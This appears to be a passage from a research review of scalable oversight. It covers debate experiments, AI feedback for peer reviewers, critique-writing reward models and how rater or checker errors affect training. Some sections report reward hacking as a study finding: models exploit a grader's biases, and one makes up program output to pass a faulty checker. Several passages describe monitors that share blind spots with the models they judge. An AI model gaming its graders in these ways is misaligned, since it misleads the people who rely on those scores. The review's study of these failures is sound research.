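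Teaching quality also has no answer key. One researcher settled the reference ratings after reading the experts' first ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments, so the reference may be biased towards the AI. To check for this, the researchers also compared ratings with the average of the experts' first ratings, leaving out the highest and lowest on each scale. That average is independent of the AI, but it has the same weakness as the five-rater reference in OpenAI's summary study, which penalised raters who noticed something the group had missed.

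## Argument, peer review and advice

Essays, reviews of research papers and pieces of advice have no answer key. Their flaws may include conclusions that the evidence barely supports, important omissions, or recommendations that would serve the reader badly. An able critic can find such flaws in almost any text, because no text covers everything. So a rater who sees only the objections learns little about how good the text is, and also needs to know how well the objections stand up to a reply.

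In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

### One argument, with and without a reply

Suppose someone writes that a town's secondary school should start at 9:30 instead of 8:30. Teenagers fall asleep late, the writer says, and when a school in the next town made the change, absences there fell by a fifth. A rater working alone gives the text 6 out of 7. (The example and its figures are invented.)

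A critic objects that a mild winter may have reduced absences and that the writer ignores the school buses, which already carry the primary school's pupils at 9:30. Both points sound sensible, so the rater lowers her score to 4.

In a debate, a second model defends the text. It replies that absences didn't fall at two schools in the next town, which had the same winter but kept their old hours. The rater looks up the attendance figures, confirms this and drops the objection about the winter. The defender's only answer about the buses is that timetables can change, so the rater keeps that objection and settles on a score of 5.

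The reply stopped her from marking the text down for a flaw it didn't have. But the defender could have falsely claimed that the bus company had spare vehicles, and she might then have gone back to 6. Replies improve verdicts only if they lead raters to drop false objections more often than true ones.

In the earlier calculation for the vague task, a critic raised the rater's accuracy by only one point, to 61%. If replies persuade her to drop half of the false objections she would have accepted and a fifth of the true ones, her accuracy rises to 65%. If they persuade her to drop half of each, it stays at 61% despite the extra reading.

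### Which tasks gained from debate

Early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers argued for one of two answers to questions about long stories and picked extracts to support their case. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with each story and did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments.

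Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, so the team suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers added counter-arguments, and 16 selected judges had five minutes for each judgement. Judges who read everything chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw only the story and the extracts, but the difference wasn't significant. Weak AI can't explain the failure, because skilled people wrote the arguments, which the researchers rated above 7 out of 10 on average.

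Two years later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine sets of questions with language models as both debaters and judges. They compared four judge models after a debate with the same models answering alone:

| Questions about | Could the judge see what the debaters saw? | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|
| An article | No, only quotations from it | More accurate, except for the weakest judge |
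| Knowledge, mathematics, code and logic | Yes | Better for one judge, no clear difference for another, worse for the weakest and the strongest |
| Images with text | Yes | No significant difference (one judge tested) |

Debate mainly helped judges who lacked the article, and even they did worse than judges who could read all of it. A rater can read the whole essay, including any weak inferences, so these results give little reason to expect a critic to help her judge those. An omission is more like the hidden article, because the critic can supply a fact that the essay leaves out, such as the buses.

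Kenton and colleagues found that every model they tested was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. When a model chose which answer to defend and chose wrongly, judges were much less likely to believe it if another model argued back. When it chose correctly, judges did slightly worse with an opponent than without one.

It is less clear that the two sides have to answer each other. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with two separate one-sided arguments, one for each answer. On easier questions the judge model was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 82.2% after the separate arguments, and on harder ones 65.7% and 62.0%. With an argument for only one side, accuracy fell to 73.5% on easier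 questions and 56.7% on harder ones, so most of the benefit came from hearing both cases.

An essay argues for its own conclusion, so an essay plus a critique is a one-round debate. This counts against the idea that one critic is too few, as does more recent evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, compared with when the judge saw only the first model's defense of its answer. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The judges in these three pairs became better at rejecting wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before.

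The gain depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the judge checking the critic's claims rather than simply reporting them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, where judges checked much less once they had a critique.

Both conditions are harder to meet with essays. A judge can work through a counterexample to a program, but often has no comparable way to check a claim that an inference is weak. The critic in this experiment could also agree with the answer, so its objections were informative. A critic whose job is to find faults in an essay will object to good and bad essays alike. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to what they call "fuzzier" domains.

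### People judging claims about COVID-19

The best evidence on how people judge contested subjects comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked all 121 claims against journal articles.

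Each judge first gave a verdict and a level of confidence. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In the other sessions, one copy argued for a verdict picked at random, which was wrong about half the time. The judges then gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Debate's final lead |
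|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate added about seven points in both groups. Its lead over the single adviser was larger among people with mainstream beliefs because the adviser made their judgments worse and those of the sceptical judges somewhat better.

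A single adviser who contradicts the judge's first verdict does much the same job as a critic. The published figures show how often people with mainstream beliefs gave way to such an adviser, and how often they changed their minds after a debate:

| Judge's first verdict | Changed after one adviser argued against it | Changed after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60.5% | 13% |
| Wrong | 77.5% | 43% |

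(The debate column follows from other published figures.)

A lone adviser arguing for a falsehood persuaded three in five of the people who had started out right. With an opponent present, only about one in eight changed their minds. The opponent made false arguments less persuasive by more than three quarters, and true ones by less than half. An opponent's replies help only if they weaken false arguments more than true ones. Using these rates in the vague-task calculation, with the other invented values unchanged, gives an accuracy of 63% with a lone critic and 67% with a debate.

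The single-adviser rates come from only 76 and 40 sessions, though. No group reconsidered its verdicts without AI, so some of the gain from debate may come from taking a second look. The sceptical judges were also harder to mislead. Only 39% of those who began with the right verdict gave it up when a single adviser argued against it.

The COVID-19 claims were contested in public, but each had a checked answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has the same limit. In that study, debate raised people's accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase could easily be due to chance. The contrast in the title between humans and weaker models is a reason for caution about the results of Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues,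 who used only model judges.

Debate also doesn't always raise people's accuracy on questions with known answers. When Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both options, the arguments clearly helped only where the model had been wrong. None of these experiments asked people to grade an essay or its reasoning.

### AI feedback for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers of scientific papers write critiques that point out weak evidence and missing comparisons, and their scores help decide which papers a conference accepts. A large trial tested whether AI feedback improves these critiques.

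Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran an experiment at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could send private suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore.

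The feedback targeted vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new objections. In one case a reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Corrections like this were rare, even though a reviewer who has misread a paper is the most likely to give it the wrong score. The system had to be certain of a misunderstanding and quote the passage that proved it, so it mostly asked reviewers to be more specific.

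Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that the system judged already good enough and those whose feedback failed its quality checks. Counting all of these as unrevised would lower the rate to 22.4%, still more than twice the control group's. By a model's count, reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, less than a fifth of the total.

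Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the sample included only reviewers who had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure describes those who used the feedback most. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and sometimes the extra words came from the AI. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word.

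The trial therefore shows that AI can help people write more specific criticism. It didn't measure whether reviewers judged the papers more correctly. The feedback did not significantly affect the average change in scores. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of those with none, a gap that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not show which decisions were better, because nobody had a reliable verdict on each paper. Thakkar and colleagues mention an experiment at another conference in 2014, where two committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions.

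In a follow-up study, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 51 of the ICLR reviewers about the system and interviewed nine of them. One described the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, and several of those who made no changes complained that the suggestions dealt only with wording. The participants probably aren't typical, since they volunteered and 57% of them said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial.

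Conferences have since let AI write whole reviews. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave one to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). In a survey with 5,834 responses, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These are opinions, some from people whose papers were under review. It would be better to plant known errors in papers and record whether reviewers who read an AI critique reject those papers more often without also rejecting more sound ones.

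### Medical, legal and personal advice

A brief search found no trials in which raters or professionals judged medical advice while seeing a critic's objections. The search didn't cover legal or personal advice, where such trials may exist. The closest study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), tested a model that gives answers instead of criticising them. In it, 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with the model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

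The physicians were experts, yet citations affected their judgement in both directions:

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and took up the correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and gave way to the wrong advice | 8% | 65% |

The citations made the advice more persuasive but left the physicians worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between their responses to correct and wrong advice shrank from 26 points to 12. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, selected quotations helped raters and did not harm them where the assistant was wrong. One possible reason is that a quotation shows the reader the evidence, while a busy physician may take a citation as a sign that evidence exists. The questions with cited advice may also have differed from the others. A critic that backs its objections with references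 could have the same effect as the citations did, and a false objection that cites a real journal article might be especially hard to dismiss.

For law, the evidence covers only the critic's half of the task, because the tests in *FindTheFlaws* didn't show the models' objections to raters.

Personal advice is even harder to test, because an objection can be true without showing a flaw in the advice. Suppose a woman asks whether to lend her brother a large sum, and the assistant says yes and suggests a written agreement. A critic objects that he may never repay it. That may well be true, but it isn't a flaw in the advice if she would rather lose the money than see him lose his home. A rater can't tell without knowing what she wants. Shi and colleagues' raters had the same problem when they judged replies without seeing the earlier conversation.

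## Whether assisted ratings train better models

Developers collect ratings to train models, so critique assistance is worthwhile only if it improves the trained model. For that to happen, a critic must help raters find more flaws, and finding them must make the raters' verdicts more accurate. A reward model trained on those verdicts must then score answers more accurately, and a language model optimised for those scores must give better answers. Nearly all the experiments with people measure only the flaws found or the accuracy of the verdicts.

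### The missing training experiment

McAleese and colleagues assumed that assisted ratings would train better models. They write that an ideal test would compare the models RLHF produces with and without critique assistance for the contractors, but that this was too expensive. In such a test, one group of raters would judge a set of answers alone and another would judge the same answers with a critic. The developer would train a reward model on each set of ratings, train a copy of the same language model against each reward model, and have judges compare the two copies on new questions.

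"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also notes that the best balance between completeness and false objections for training is unknown. Finding it would have required an even more expensive experiment, with a separate round of rating and training for each setting of CriticGPT's search.

A limited search of preprints found no study that ran either experiment with human raters, for code or for prose, though company reports or news coverage may describe one. Elasky and colleagues come close for programming problems. They asked whether a critic leads to better reward labels, but they used models as judges.

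Training models on ratings collected without critics is routine. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people, who could search the internet but not use language models. Training Llama 3.3 70B on the English ratings raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult real-life requests on which a model judges the answers, from 62.4 to 87.0. Assisted ratings would have to beat 87.0. Wang and colleagues also discarded comparisons on which raters strongly disagreed, either because the task was too subjective or because some raters had missed something important. A critic might make the second kind usable by pointing out what those raters missed.

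A fair comparison between a model trained on critic-assisted ratings and one trained on unassisted ratings would need final judges who work without the critic. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people sorted quotations under 20 subjective labels, and some did so after seeing a model's suggestions. GPT-4's suggestions had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone, but the models tested scored significantly higher against the labels of people who had reviewed suggestions. Critic-assisted judges could likewise overrate the model that had learned to satisfy the critic.

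### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose a rater rejects a share D of the flawed answers and a share F of the sound ones, and that her mistakes fall at random. She approves 1 − F of the sound answers and 1 − D of the flawed ones, so a sound answer earns more reward on average by

(1 − F) − (1 − D) = D − F

In the invented figures for one rater's verdicts, this gap is 20 points when she works alone, 57 with a critic on the checkable task and 22 with a critic on the vague one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, cite a theoretical result that a model can still learn perfectly from random errors as long as the gap is above zero. A narrow gap only slows training. If so, a critic would speed up training on the checkable task and make little difference on the vague one.

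Mistakes that a critic causes are unlikely to fall at random. Most of the objections in OpenAI's summary study were that the summary left something out. Suppose that raters who see such objections choose the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model has to score the longer summary higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If raters favor long summaries, the reward model will score long summaries too high in general, and collecting more ratings won't help because the new ones have the same bias. The language model then learns to write longer summaries. Carelessness has a milder effect. If one answer deserves a score 2 points higher than another, careful raters pick it 88% of the time. If raters choose at random in a fifth of cases, they pick it about 80% of the time and the lead shrinks to 1.4, but the better answer still scores higher.

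*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about biases that raters share because they work under similar conditions, and adds that optimisation can make such a bias more visible in the model's answers. By contrast, in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded ratings stayed stable under a systematic shift in the ratings and lost accuracy under random errors. But that shift imitated raters who use the scale differently, which probably leaves most answers in the same order, whereas a bias towards long answers changes the order.

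Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error by adding known faults to a program that checks sums with decimals, and then training two small models against it:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Passes some wrong answers, or rejects some right ones, at random | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
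| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost no right answers |

In the last case, the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. A fault in the checker could cause collapse even if it rarely affected the answers at the start of training, so its initial error rate didn't predict the damage.

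Raters can pass wrong answers because they miss flaws, or reject right answers because they accept false objections. On the vague task, the critic leads the rater to pass far fewer flawed answers but reject far more sound ones, so her accuracy barely changes. In the arithmetic experiment, however, consistently passing wrong answers did far more harm than consistently rejecting right ones, so assisted ratings might train a better model even where they are no more accurate.

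There are two reasons to doubt this for prose. First, the arithmetic model could escape a wrong rejection by laying out the same right answer differently, but a model whose essays repeatedly draw the objection that they ignore the other side might learn to hedge every conclusion, which makes the essays worse. Second, the flaws that still get through are those that both the rater and the critic miss, and these are the most likely to be consistent.

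Critics seem to share blind spots with the models they check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable. Using a critic from another company may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on preference data, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. These results are all about model judges, and a human rater may notice a flaw that every model misses.

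The size of the harm is uncertain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports an experiment in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. The review also cites work in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than it was before, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it. It isn't clear that these thresholds apply to comparisons made by people. Results on noisy rewards for code help little here, because the controlled experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) leave out persistent blind spots.

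When answers can be checked, a developer can at least screen out misleading critiques before training on them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revises its answer after reading a weaker model's critique. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a second check for relevance and usefulness. The first check can't be applied to an essay, which has no correct answer.

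### Reward models that write a critique first

Some reward models write a critique before they score an answer or choose between two. *EnGRICH* lists GenRM, from 2024, among the earlier designs. These models replace the human rater, so testing them can show whether writing objections improves a model's verdicts but not whether it improves a person's.

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on all their ratings and tested them on RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the correct answer from a pair that people have checked. The scores are percentages:

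| Subject | Score only | Critique, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Code | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Safety | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Overall | 78.5 | 82.7 |

Reward models that wrote a critique did about nine points better than score-only models in mathematics and code, but no better in chat. This is weak evidence that code is a special case, because the wrong answers in the chat set contain inserted errors, sometimes a single changed word, so their flaws are fairly clear-cut too. The two kinds of reward model also started from different language models. The researchers couldn't make the critique version work with the first model they tried, so they switched to one trained to reason before answering, and that change may account for much of the gain in mathematics and code. They judged critique-writing reward models too slow for RLHF, at over 100 times the computation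 per score, and apparently used only the score-only kind to train Llama.

A right verdict can also rest on a poor critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' critiques of everyday answers with human critiques of the same answers. When the model picked the better answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model preferred the better of two accounts of the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct, while the human critique pointed out historical errors in the other. Right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics because a model can hardly guess the result, whereas a model choosing between two answers can guess right half the time.

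Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparing, and the researchers checked it on only 49 examples. It correctly judged whether a critique was sound in 92% of them when it could compare the main points with those of a human critique, and in 73% when it had to judge without one. The human critiques evidently contained information that the model lacked.

The same researchers then rewarded a model for agreeing with the human critique as well as for picking the right answer. It picked more accurately than a model rewarded only for its picks. *EnGRICH* extends the idea to data without critiques. People had written critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 comparisons. One model learned from these to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and it also wrote lists for the other 48,000 comparisons. A second model marked each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique.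 The reward model received extra reward for covering the points, but only when its verdict was right.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised the average score across seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for one starting model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for another. Scores on the two creative and literary writing benchmarks rose by between 2.4 and 5.1 points, about as much as the average.

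The study also covers the last part of the chain. The researchers trained copies of a small chat model for 100 steps against different reward models:

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained on verdicts and human critiques (*EnGRICH*) | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

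IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed precise instructions, such as a word limit, and the other two tests use model judges. Training the reward model on verdicts alone raised the scores from the model judges but slightly lowered the IFEval score. Training it with critiques raised all three scores, by two to three points more than training on verdicts alone.

This is the closest result to the missing experiment, and it shows that critiques written by people can lead to a better model. But people wrote those critiques as training data, whereas in critique assistance raters edit a critic's draft. If they change little of it, their critiques may contain less of the information that made the human-written ones useful. The finished models were also not judged by people.

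The critic's quality also matters. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a model critic rated the individual steps of a model that searches for answers to multi-step questions. Training with a larger critic gave the best average result over four sets of questions. The most accurate model the researchers tested agreed with people's ratings of the steps about 80% of the time.

### Written feedback on stories and research plans

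*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks that experts can judge but no program can check, where experts have time to judge only a few answers. A strong model took the place of the human expert in training a weaker one. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on writing 1,000-word stories. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5 on planning first experiments for AI alignment projects.

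The expert wrote detailed feedback on a sample of answers and scored each one. A weaker grader, built from the model in training, learned from this feedback and then supplied the rewards. If such a grader is never updated, the model soon learns to exploit its biases, and the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. Ye and Benton therefore paused training at intervals, collected fresh feedback and updated the grader.

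They measured success by the share of a gap that each method closed:

gap recovered = (expert's score after the method − score before training) / (score after training directly on the expert's scores − score before training)

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 points for research plans, but it used roughly 100,000 expert judgements.

| Method | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
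|---|---|---|
| Weak grader without feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback placed in the grader's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, 80% of the gap is about 31 points, compared with 3 for the weak grader alone. For research plans, putting the feedback in the prompt was no better than the weak grader, so only fine-tuning helped in both settings.

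Critique assistance produces written criticism, but standard RLHF discards it and keeps only the verdict. Ye and Benton tested the effect of discarding written feedback on stories, using the same amount of data for each grader. A grader trained only on the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on both the scores and the written feedback held up much better. A grader trained on the written feedback alone did as well as the one trained on both. However, the score-only grader also gave its number without writing any reasoning first, and that alone may have made it easier to exploit.

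If the result holds for human experts, a developer could gain from assisted ratings by training on the objections that raters confirm, even if the verdicts barely improve. The study can't show that it holds, because a model played the expert throughout. That model both wrote the feedback and scored the final stories and plans, so a story that matched its preferences would count as a success. Its scores for the same story varied by four or five points between attempts. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they describe their expert's feedback as a simplification of real experts' preferences.
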